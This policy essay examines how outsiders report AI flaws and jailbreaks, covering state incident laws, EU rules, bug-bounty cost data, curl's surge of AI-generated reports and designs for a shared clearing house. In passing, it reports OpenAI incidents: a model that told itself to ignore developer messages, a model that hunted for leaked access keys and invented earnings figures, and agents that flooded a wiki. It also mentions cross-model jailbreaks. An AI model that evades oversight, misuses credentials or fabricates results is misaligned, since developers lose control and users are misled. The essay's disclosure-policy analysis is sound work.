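The two states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words, and both definitions cover four kinds of incident. The first is theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this results in death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single event. The fourth, which requires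 no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

Almost none of the flaws that outsiders report would qualify as critical safety incidents. Invented court decisions and biased hiring fall far below the threshold. Even the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI, which produced instructions for a chemical weapon, would qualify only if someone used the instructions and caused a catastrophe.

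An earlier text of the New York State Senate's bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which left more room for warnings before a disaster than the final law does. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the bill rewritten using California's law as the base, with a few stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final definition of an incident appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

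New York's deadline is still stricter than California's because it is much shorter and starts as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. A developer therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

### What happens to an outsider's report

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already has a working portal, described on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where members of the public and developers can submit reports in confidence. The sender has to give the date, describe the incident and explain why it qualifies. Explaining why it qualifies is difficult for outsiders, who seldom know how much computing power went into a model or what its developer has seen internally.

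Under both state laws, the responsible office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Neither law requires the office to answer an outsider or pass the report to the developer, as a clearing house for flaws would.

The public will also learn little from the reports. CalMatters (2025) points out that people cannot obtain them through records requests in California, and that even legislators' copies may have trade secrets removed. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Some secrecy is justified while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but researchers will not be able to tell from totals whether a developer reported a particular incident or described it accurately.

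SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation when they report dangers to certain authorities, but it does not protect independent researchers. Even firms that evaluate models for developers are not covered, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer could stop hiring an evaluator who reported concerns to the state, and the evaluator would have no remedy under this law.

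The laws help outsiders more by requiring a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on those uses, and a way to contact the company. A reporter would then have someone to write to and a public statement to compare with the model's behaviour, which is roughly where coordinated flaw disclosure begins. However, the developer doesn't have to reply, promise any error rate or describe the filters around the model.

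Penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. A researcher who believes a company hid an incident can tell the state but can't enforce the reporting duty.

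### The European rules and their delay

Article 73 has a lower threshold than the American laws. A single death, serious harm to one person's health, or serious damage to property or the environment is enough. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, so a hiring system that illegally discriminated against applicants could trigger a report even if it injured no one. Of the three laws, only the EU's clearly covers the kind of bias that many company policies exclude.

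It is also the furthest from practical use. Longpre and colleagues' *FLARE-AI* cites Article 73 as an example of rules that are beginning to make incident reporting compulsory. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until those dates.

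General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT come under separate EU rules and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had filled a German wiki with their own messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the incident did not fit cleanly into either category.

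### Ten state bills and AI-assisted research

Many researchers also use AI models to look for weaknesses in other systems. In August 2026 the advocacy project Disclose.io reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states. Four of the bills had become law. The review, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), found that none of the bills punishes researchers or creates a new offence for them, but that they also lack a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model.

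The review warns that the bills could indirectly affect security testers by requiring large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. A tester with a client's permission may ask a model the same questions as a criminal, and a developer worried about its legal duties has another reason to refuse them both. Disclose.io labels this an inference and notes that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Few testers could cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but developers restrict a model's abilities long before anyone reaches those thresholds.

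Connecticut's law handles this best. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system, so a test with the owner's permission isn't an attack. A safe harbour could stop a developer from refusing the request or closing the tester's account, but this definition doesn't. It would also offer little help to someone testing the developer's own model without permission.

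### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

Companies can disclose more than the law requires. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI described six incidents in which its models had misbehaved (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

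OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, will take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

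Twelve business days is about 16 calendar days, so the second target is close to California's 15-day limit. But OpenAI's procedure covers many more kinds of behaviour, including some that hurt nobody, and makes the results public. It was also a clear change for the company, because ten months earlier the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a review of AI companies' safety practices, had found no OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

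Some of the six incidents resemble the deception category in the state laws, because the models hid things from their developer. Those incidents would qualify only if they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and invented earnings figures probably don't. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered OpenAI's recent incidents, including the messages on the wiki. He wants lawmakers to expand those laws because companies can abandon voluntary promises.

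The record so far supports his concern. The oldest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it. The new targets may shorten such delays, but OpenAI decides which track each case goes on, and security or legal concerns can postpone the details. The procedure sets no penalty if OpenAI misses its own deadline.

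The procedure also requires an employee to start it. Dave Kuszmar, who struggled to reach OpenAI about a jailbreak in 2024, would have had to find someone inside the company willing to flag his report before either time limit began.

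## What software security shows about volume and cost

OpenAI's staff would have to read every outside report if each one started the company's disclosure clock. AI developers publish little about how many reports they receive or what it costs to review them, but the software industry has a much longer record. Netscape pioneered the bug bounty in 1995, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021). Researchers have since studied whether publicity makes companies fix flaws faster, and whether finding flaws through bounties costs less than having employees find them. Their findings mostly favour outside reporting, but most of the data come from years when finding a flaw took a skilled person a long time. AI has since made finding flaws much faster, but people still have to review the reports.

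### Does publicity speed up patches?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared how quickly vendors patched public and private vulnerabilities. They estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of patching a private flaw on any given day, half of its private flaws would still be open after about 69 days. At 2.5 per cent a day, half would still be open after about 27 days.

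The raw data seem to show the opposite. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the same research group's figures for 2001 to 2003 as a survival curve, which shows how many flaws remain unpatched over time. The curve contradicted the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Both results could be right. If finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first, privately reported flaws would appear to be patched faster even if publicity made every vendor work faster. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but not for unrecorded differences.

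Attackers can also read public announcements of flaws, so publicity is probably safest when used as a deadline. An ordinary embargo works this way, giving the developer until a set date to fix a flaw before it is made public. Some AI bounties have confidentiality agreements with no end date, which removes the pressure to fix the flaw.

### What a valid report costs

Three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid an average of $485 a day and Mozilla $658, according to Network Computing, while one browser developer cost about $500 a day. The researchers concluded that bounties were 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring.

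Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* uses data from 212 programmes on HackerOne and 99 on Bugcrowd, collected in the winter of 2018–19. The average HackerOne programme cost about $84,000 a year for an expected 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical, or about $540 per valid report. The paper estimates the first-year cost of an additional software engineer at $65,133, based on London salaries, so the average programme cost more than one engineer but less than two.

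Costs varied widely around the average. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the daily cost is $126 to $334, or about $46,000 to $122,000 a year, and one company spent nearly $1 million a year. Walshe and Simpson had no figures for how many vulnerabilities an engineer would find, so they could compare costs but not value for money.

Their estimate also leaves out the salaries of the people who read the reports. Only 4 to 5 per cent of reports to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment, according to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), which summarises an MIT study. At that rate, 156 valid reports would come with about 3,000 to 3,700 others. If rejecting each one took half an hour, the work would take one person most of a year and add roughly an engineer's salary to the cost. HackerOne's chief executive called the MIT study unrepresentative,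 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the percentage does vary widely between programmes.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found bounties cost-effective, using HackerOne's private data and a statistical method meant to separate cause from correlation. Ng worked for HackerOne. Together, the studies are good evidence that bounties were a cheap way to find software flaws, at least for companies that could afford to review the reports.

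Paying more may not bring in many more reports. Walshe and Simpson found that the average bounty explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in the number of reports a programme received. This is weak evidence about what would happen if one company raised its rewards, since companies with well-secured products may pay more because flaws in them are hard to find.

### curl and the flood of reports

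The best public record of what happens when report volume rises comes from curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project's security work almost every week. In September 2025 the project was getting three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Seven experienced maintainers assessed the reports, usually with several people working on each one. Each assessment took from hours to several days, and only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

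Many of the false reports came from AI. Slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one that described a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen. According to the technology news site LWN, Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

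By April 2026, the reports were arriving at slightly more than twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 11 April. By June there was more than one a day, and for several days in October there were about ten a day, according to his emails of 5 June and 24 October.

But the invented reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says the change came in the spring and that AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate, though far too long. The end of the bounty may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but AI models were also improving, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

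Accurate reports have made curl safer. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). No other group or person has found as many. The project published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, according to Stenberg's email of 16 October.

They have also exhausted the maintainers. A false report can be quick to dismiss, but an accurate one needs careful study even if the problem is trivial. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. He writes that the project could not simply dismiss low-severity reports, because the CVE Program has an appeals process and someone else would issue the ID if curl refused. An appeals process protects reporters from a stubborn vendor, but it also limits how much work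 an overloaded vendor can turn away.

On 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions had fallen below high severity. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that each new report gets a label marking it for assessment, and anyone can comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The policy may spread the work among more people, but it does not reduce the work per report. It also lets attackers see a flaw before users have the fix.

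### Real bugs with the wrong label

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that uses AI to check open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

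41 of the 45 findings identified real problems, but only five qualified as vulnerabilities. Some of the disagreement arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Most of the bugs were worth fixing, but the maintainers had to examine all 45 findings as possible security problems. Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

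Stenberg wrote in an email on 14 November that the curl project had joined the service after Anthropic found a high-severity vulnerability in curl. He later wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. A vendor would therefore miss dangerous flaws if it ignored all AI-generated reports, but accepting every severity rating would waste much of its time.

AI has made part of the review easier because reporters can now produce a proof of concept, which used to be hard work, with what Stenberg calls "just a prompt or two". But a proof of concept only shows that the software misbehaves. Someone still has to decide whether an attacker could benefit, and Stenberg finds that both AI models and human reporters are bad at this.

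AI also increases the number of duplicate reports, because several people run the same tools on the same code. When curl publishes a fix, researchers immediately use their models to look for similar mistakes and gaps in the fix. This can uncover related flaws, but each fix also brings more reports.

In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme run with the security firm Trail of Bits, security engineers review the AI's findings and help to write patches, so the finder's side does some of the checking. This divides the work better than sending raw output to maintainers, but it depends on a company being willing to pay the engineers, and most reporters have nobody to check their work.

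### The shared databases

The volume of reports also strains the databases that other organisations rely on. AI Village wrote in 2024 that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) could not keep up with the number of reports. Two years later, NIST limited which records it would analyse promptly. AI Village also said that curl had started issuing its own CVE IDs because of disagreements with the NVD over individual vulnerabilities. Issuing its own IDs gives a project more control over what counts as a vulnerability in its software, but also more administrative work.

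In April 2025 MITRE, which runs the CVE Program under a US government contract, warned that the contract was about to expire. CISA extended it at the last moment. Hundreds of organisations share the work of issuing CVE IDs, but the programme itself depended on one government's budget. A shared body for AI flaws could face the same risk.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI expects AI to find many more serious flaws in the coming months. In October 2026 it proposed a process for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, based on two months of work on flaws in the programming language PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

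1. The software's maintainers and the researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example.
3. The people handling the flaw inform governments.
4. Once the plans for the fix and its disclosure have settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
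5. After the patch comes out, they publish guidance and help operators install it.

Under the plan, early access depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Maintainers make the final decision. Everyone gets only the information their job requires, which may be a few warning signs or a working exploit. If the flaw leaks or attackers start using it, the group reconsiders the timetable.

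Even if nobody leaks a flaw, someone else may find it. One security firm found one of the PHP flaws with an OpenAI model, and another firm independently found both. OpenAI has asked for advice on how long the embargo should last and how to balance early notice against the risk of leaks.

The plan would help with a few dangerous flaws that affect many products. It would do little for a project like curl that receives hundreds of minor reports, and it depends on maintainers having time to supervise five stages of disclosure. It also concerns software flaws found by AI, not flaws in AI models. Its rules on early notice could still be useful for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, since some companies may need more time to update their filters.

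### When a backlog grows

Better reports can overwhelm a team that could cope with bad ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three analysts at an AI company can each spend 35 hours a week on reports, or 105 hours in total. They need 30 minutes to reject an invalid report and four hours to investigate a valid one.

Let *N* be the number of reports per week, *p* the share that are valid, and *H* the staff hours available. The backlog grows when *N* × [4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)] is greater than *H*.

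| Invented case | Reports per week | Share valid | Hours needed | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 120 | 10% | 102 | None |
| More reports | 180 | 10% | 153 | About 56 more each week |
| Better reports | 120 | 30% | 186 | About 52 more each week |

In an ordinary week the team has three hours to spare. If 30 additional reports arrived in one week, reviewing them would take about 25 hours, and the team would need about eight weeks to catch up. Average workload can therefore hide the risk of a backlog, especially if many people report the same flaw within days.

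The third case resembles what happened to curl. The number of reports stays the same, but three times as many are valid and the work nearly doubles. The company spends fewer hours per valid report, about five compared with eight and a half in an ordinary week. But rejecting every invalid report instantly would save only 42 hours, and the team would still fall behind. It would need more staff, a faster way to investigate valid reports, or a rule for postponing the least serious ones.

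### Filters and the people they exclude

Filters work better in the second case, where 162 of the 180 weekly reports are invalid. The next table shows how three filters might perform in that case. The numbers are again invented, so they illustrate the trade-offs but don't show which filter is best.

| Filter | Valid reports reviewed, out of 18 | Invalid reports reviewed | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
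| None | 18, with delays | 162 | 153 |
| Reputation: only people with a valid past report | 14 | 76 | 94 |
| Automatic reproduction: software tests each claim first | 16 | 32 | 80 |
| Deposit: the sender loses $20 if the report is invalid | 14 | 49 | about 81 |

A reputation rule would exclude newcomers, such as Farley at DEF CON. In Walshe and Simpson's data, the top 100 users of HackerOne had submitted about 57 per cent of the vulnerability reports. A company that accepted reports only from them would miss the other 43 per cent. The rule would be even worse for AI flaws, because a nurse who notices dangerous medical advice may only ever have one flaw to report. A fairer version would review trusted reporters first and use the remaining 11 hours for a random sample of newcomers' reports, which in this example would be enough for about 17 of the 90.

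Automatic reproduction would exclude people who can't write a test that a computer can run. It would also miss intermittent flaws. If a model gives a harmful answer 3 per cent of the time and the software tries the prompt ten times, it will get no harmful answers about 74 per cent of the time. The software would need many more attempts, and someone would have to define which answers are harmful. Automatic reproduction wouldn't have removed curl's largest group of findings in November, because those 36 bugs were real.

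A deposit would exclude people with little money, people who can't easily make international payments, and reporters who need to stay anonymous. It may also fail to stop speculators. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning a $500 bounty would, on average, win $50 and lose $18 in deposits per report, so sending weak reports would still be profitable. The deposit would have to exceed about $55 to change that. Where there is no bounty, people would have to risk their own money to help a company, even if the deposit were small. The company shouldn't keep the deposits, because it would then profit from rejecting reports.

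curl uses milder rules. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in a long AI-generated text. This costs an honest reporter a few minutes, though it is harder for people who don't write English well. The project also lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI. An AI company could similarly limit how many unreviewed reports each person may have. That would slow down a prolific researcher but wouldn't prevent a first-time reporter from being heard, although someone could evade the limit with several accounts.

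### Where the comparison with AI flaws fails

Experience with software security applies best when an AI flaw causes an ordinary security breach. Piao and colleagues describe a view in which only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Companies can count and sort such flaws, and pay people who report them, much as they do now. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* separates these flaws from other AI problems by excluding jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses.

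The bounty studies are a poor guide to the cost of these excluded flaws. Their figures depend on counting separate vulnerabilities, but two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness, and a report of a systematic flaw needs many examples. A figure of $540 per valid report could therefore far understate the cost of studying biased hiring advice, even before the company pays for a review.

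AI flaws also often take much longer to fix than vulnerabilities in curl, which Stenberg says are usually fixed quickly once confirmed. Hiring more analysts would shorten the queue of unread reports, but confirmed flaws could then pile up waiting for engineers to fix them.

Outsiders can also help less with reports about a hosted chatbot than with reports about curl. Because curl's source code is public, a volunteer can check a claim and propose a repair. Users of a hosted chatbot see little besides its answers, so making the reports public would give the company more opinions without giving outsiders the evidence to settle a dispute.

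Public handling may still suit some AI flaws better than it suits software flaws. An attacker can use an unpatched weakness in curl, but has little to gain from learning that a chatbot invents court decisions. A public list of such errors would warn lawyers immediately, let them add examples from their own work, and save the chatbot's developer from reading the same complaint many times.

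## Designs for a shared body to handle reports

When a flaw affects several companies' models, each company has to read and check the same report. A clearing house would do much of that work once for all of them. It would receive reports from outsiders, assess them, pass them to every affected company and manage publication. Supporters argue that flaws often affect several developers, that reporters can't reach them all, that rivals don't warn each other, and that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own flaws. Each claim is at least partly true, but they don't all call for the same kind of organisation.

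### Do flaws affect several developers?

The clearest case of attacks working across AI services is the pair of jailbreaks that CERT/CC published in April 2025. One worked on eight services and the other on seven, each with almost exactly the same wording across services, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. However, the attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023 did not seem to work on other commercial models.

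Some safeguards are also much stronger than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models tested under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The results don't show how often one jailbreak works on several models, and a model that withstood the test may still be breakable. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

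Even a modest transfer rate would make it worth checking other models. Suppose a jailbreak for one model has a 25 per cent chance of working on each of seven others. If those chances are independent, the probability that it works on at least one of them is 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance for each model, the probability is still 52 per cent. The real figures would probably be lower, because models with similar safeguards tend to fail against the same jailbreaks.

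### Can reporters reach everyone?

Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations takes a day or more. That is a burden, but a determined researcher can manage it. Boucher's team, for example, notified 19 suppliers of programming tools. Getting a company to pay attention is harder, as Barton-Cooper found when he wrote to xAI.

A professional coordinator can also struggle to notify every affected company promptly. CERT/CC notified Meta and X about the 2025 jailbreaks later than the other companies. Its note names Microsoft's Copilot as an affected service but doesn't include Microsoft in the list of companies notified. A clearing house would therefore need to build and maintain its list of contacts before an urgent report arrived.

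### Do rivals warn each other?

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, but some sharing happens where outsiders can't see it. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to a US congressional subcommittee as "industry-supported". Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, and in February 2026 the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that they had shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks.

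The claim that rivals don't share is therefore too strong for these six companies, though it may still hold for everyone else. Of the eight services affected by the 2025 jailbreak, five belong to Forum members, but DeepSeek, Mistral and X are outside the agreement. The February update also gives no figures for the number of jailbreaks members shared or fixes that resulted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

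### Should developers be the only judges?

In a talk summarised by Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury criticised AI evaluation because "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company has the same conflict of interest when it grades a report about its own model, as in FAR.AI's disputes with developers over severity.

An outside judge would also make mistakes, and would know less than the developer about how people use the model. This is a good argument for letting reporters appeal, but a weaker one for taking the first decision away from developers.

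A common severity scale would make appeals easier, because an expert could see which score the two sides disagreed about. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed such a scale in November 2026, modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The proposed scale grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. These criteria resemble three of the four in Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. But people would use the Forum's scale to grade the failures of the companies that support the Forum.

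### Four arrangements compared

Companies and governments could organise the work in at least four ways. The industry forum and the public coordinator in the table already exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed the appeal and the independent body. They don't specify the body's legal form, but a non-profit would fit their description.

| | Developer's programme with outside appeal | Industry forum | Independent non-profit | Public coordinator |
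|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Whoever the developer admits | Member companies | Users and researchers who pass identity checks | Anyone |
| Who judges | The developer, then an outside expert | Each company that receives the information | Staff and outside specialists | The coordinator, though companies can publish a reply |
| Who pays | The developer | The industry | Developers pay for bounties; other funding is undecided | The government |
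| What stays secret | Prompts and harmful answers; other details until a fix or a set date | Whatever members exchange | Prompts and harmful answers; other details until the embargo ends | Details until the coordinator publishes |
| If a developer refuses to act | Its leaders must approve any decision to overrule the expert, and statistics record it | No stated penalty | The body publishes after the embargo | The coordinator publishes anyway |

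Adding an appeals process to existing programmes would be the smallest change. Each developer would publish a grading rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and an independent expert would use it to review disputed reports. A company could start immediately. But someone whose jailbreak worked on four companies' models would still have to deal with four programmes and perhaps four appeals. It would also change nothing at companies with no programme, where outsiders have the most trouble.

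The Frontier Model Forum's exchange, by contrast, connects companies but gives outsiders no direct access. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use a competitor's report to improve its own filters, but not to make its chatbot more popular. If an outsider reports a jailbreak to one member, the others receive it only if that member passes it on, and the outsider may never find out whether that happened.

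The Forum says the narrow scope gets information to the engineers who can use it. The narrow scope is sensible for weapons-related jailbreaks, but it mostly excludes flaws such as biased hiring advice or invented court decisions. Members also have no published deadline for acting on a warning.

The Forum argues that sharing information should not trigger a legal duty to report an incident, because companies would share less if it did. That fear is reasonable, but companies also shouldn't be able to avoid a duty by calling a report "information sharing". Lawmakers could solve both problems by making the duty depend on what happened, regardless of whom the company told. The conflict is small now because very few jailbreaks meet the definition of an incident in California's or New York's law.

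The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with NVIDIA, has announced plans for a second exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). The new exchange could reach companies outside the Forum, but unless the two exchanges connect, a warning sent to one might never reach members of the other.

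A public coordinator is the most open arrangement. CERT/CC, whose notes on the 2025 jailbreaks are sponsored by CISA, takes reports from anyone and can publish without a company's consent. Readers of its 2025 note could see that DeepSeek disagreed with it, but the public can't see when a private programme rejects a report.

CERT/CC mainly handles security problems, and reporters who use it may lose a bounty. Public money isn't always stable, as the last-minute rescue of the CVE Program's contract showed. Foreign companies may also hesitate to rely on a body funded by the US government.

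The US government's Gold Eagle programme is an AI-powered clearing house for vulnerabilities. Experts considered its promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

### The August 2026 proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to improve their own programmes now and to create a third-party clearing house for jailbreaks in the medium term. It would take reports all year, whereas some bounty programmes have opened for only a month or two and covered one kind of attack. Before accepting a report, staff would check the sender's identity and have them sign a limited confidentiality agreement.

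The identity check could deter employees who fear retaliation, and its benefit is unclear. Someone who submits a jailbreak already knows how it works, so refusing the report would not make anyone safer. It would make more sense for the clearing house to accept anonymous reports and check identity only before paying a reporter or showing them other people's findings.

Staff would then grade the jailbreak against a standard rubric, written with advice from all the leading developers. Outside specialists would check the most serious cases. A chemist, for instance, could judge whether a model's instructions would work or only sound convincing. The clearing house should give a separate grade for each model, because the same jailbreak is more dangerous on a model that is more capable in chemistry.

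Next, the clearing house would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. It could also help developers exchange defences, for example by hosting a shared dataset of jailbreaks for training their filters. A company that had seen only one version of an attack could then prepare for many others.

After the embargo ended, the reporter could publish an account under their own name and receive a bounty funded by the participating companies, so researchers would no longer have to give up a bounty to use a coordinator.

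Finally, the clearing house would publish the number of jailbreaks reported for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them. These figures could easily mislead. A popular model will attract more testers and therefore more reports, even if its safeguards are better. Average repair times leave out jailbreaks that are never fixed. Suppose one company fixes nine jailbreaks in ten days each and never fixes a tenth, while another fixes all ten in 20 days each. The first company's average is ten days and the second's is 20, although only the second has fixed every jailbreak. The clearing house should therefore also publish the share of jailbreaks that remain open after a fixed period and some measure of how much testing each model received.

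The proposal covers only jailbreaks, so it would not help the law librarian whose chatbot invents court decisions. Experts can probably agree that instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous, but they will find it harder to agree on what counts as unfair hiring advice. Longpre and colleagues warn that any definition of a reportable flaw depends on a view of how AI should behave. Resolving disputes over what counts as a flaw requires something closer to the adjudication panel in coordinated flaw disclosure.

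### Routing by tagged subscription

A clearing house also has to decide who should receive each report. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a system in which each report carries tags and organisations subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". A report with both tags would go to both. FLARE-AI also chooses recipients based on a report's contents.

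Subscriptions can bring reports to people the reporter has never heard of. A start-up that built a medical chatbot on Llama 3.3 could subscribe to the tag for that model and learn about flaws its product may have inherited.

The system depends on accurate tags, though. If a researcher tests a jailbreak only on Llama, the report won't carry the tag for a competitor's model that has the same weakness. The clearing house could test other models and add tags, or let developers subscribe to types of attack as well as to their own products.

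Leaks become more likely as more subscribers receive each report. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients and about 33 per cent with 20. An attacker could also subscribe, so the clearing house would have to vet subscribers. It could send most of them a short warning and give the working jailbreak only to developers who need it to make a fix.

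### One jailbreak and four developers

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from two invented companies, Cedar and Elm. A clearing house based on the 2026 proposal, with a 60-day embargo, might handle it as follows:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher submits the jailbreak. It worked on 17 of 20 harmful test questions with Cedar's model and 14 of 20 with Elm's. |
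| 4 | Staff reproduce the jailbreak and try it on six other models. It also works on those of two more companies, Hazel and Rowan. Specialists confirm that some answers are dangerous. |
| 5 | The clearing house notifies all four companies and a government agency, and the embargo begins. |
| 12 | Cedar, Elm and Hazel have replied, but Hazel disputes the grade. Staff try a second contact at Rowan. |
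| 26 | Cedar updates its filter and shares examples that the other companies can use. |
| 41 | Elm and Hazel update their filters. Staff check all three fixes with new questions. |
| 64 | Staff test Rowan's model again, and the jailbreak still works. Rowan has not replied. |
| 65 | The embargo ends, and the clearing house publishes a general account. |

Hazel can have an expert review the grade, but the review doesn't pause the embargo period. If it did, a company could gain time by disputing every report.

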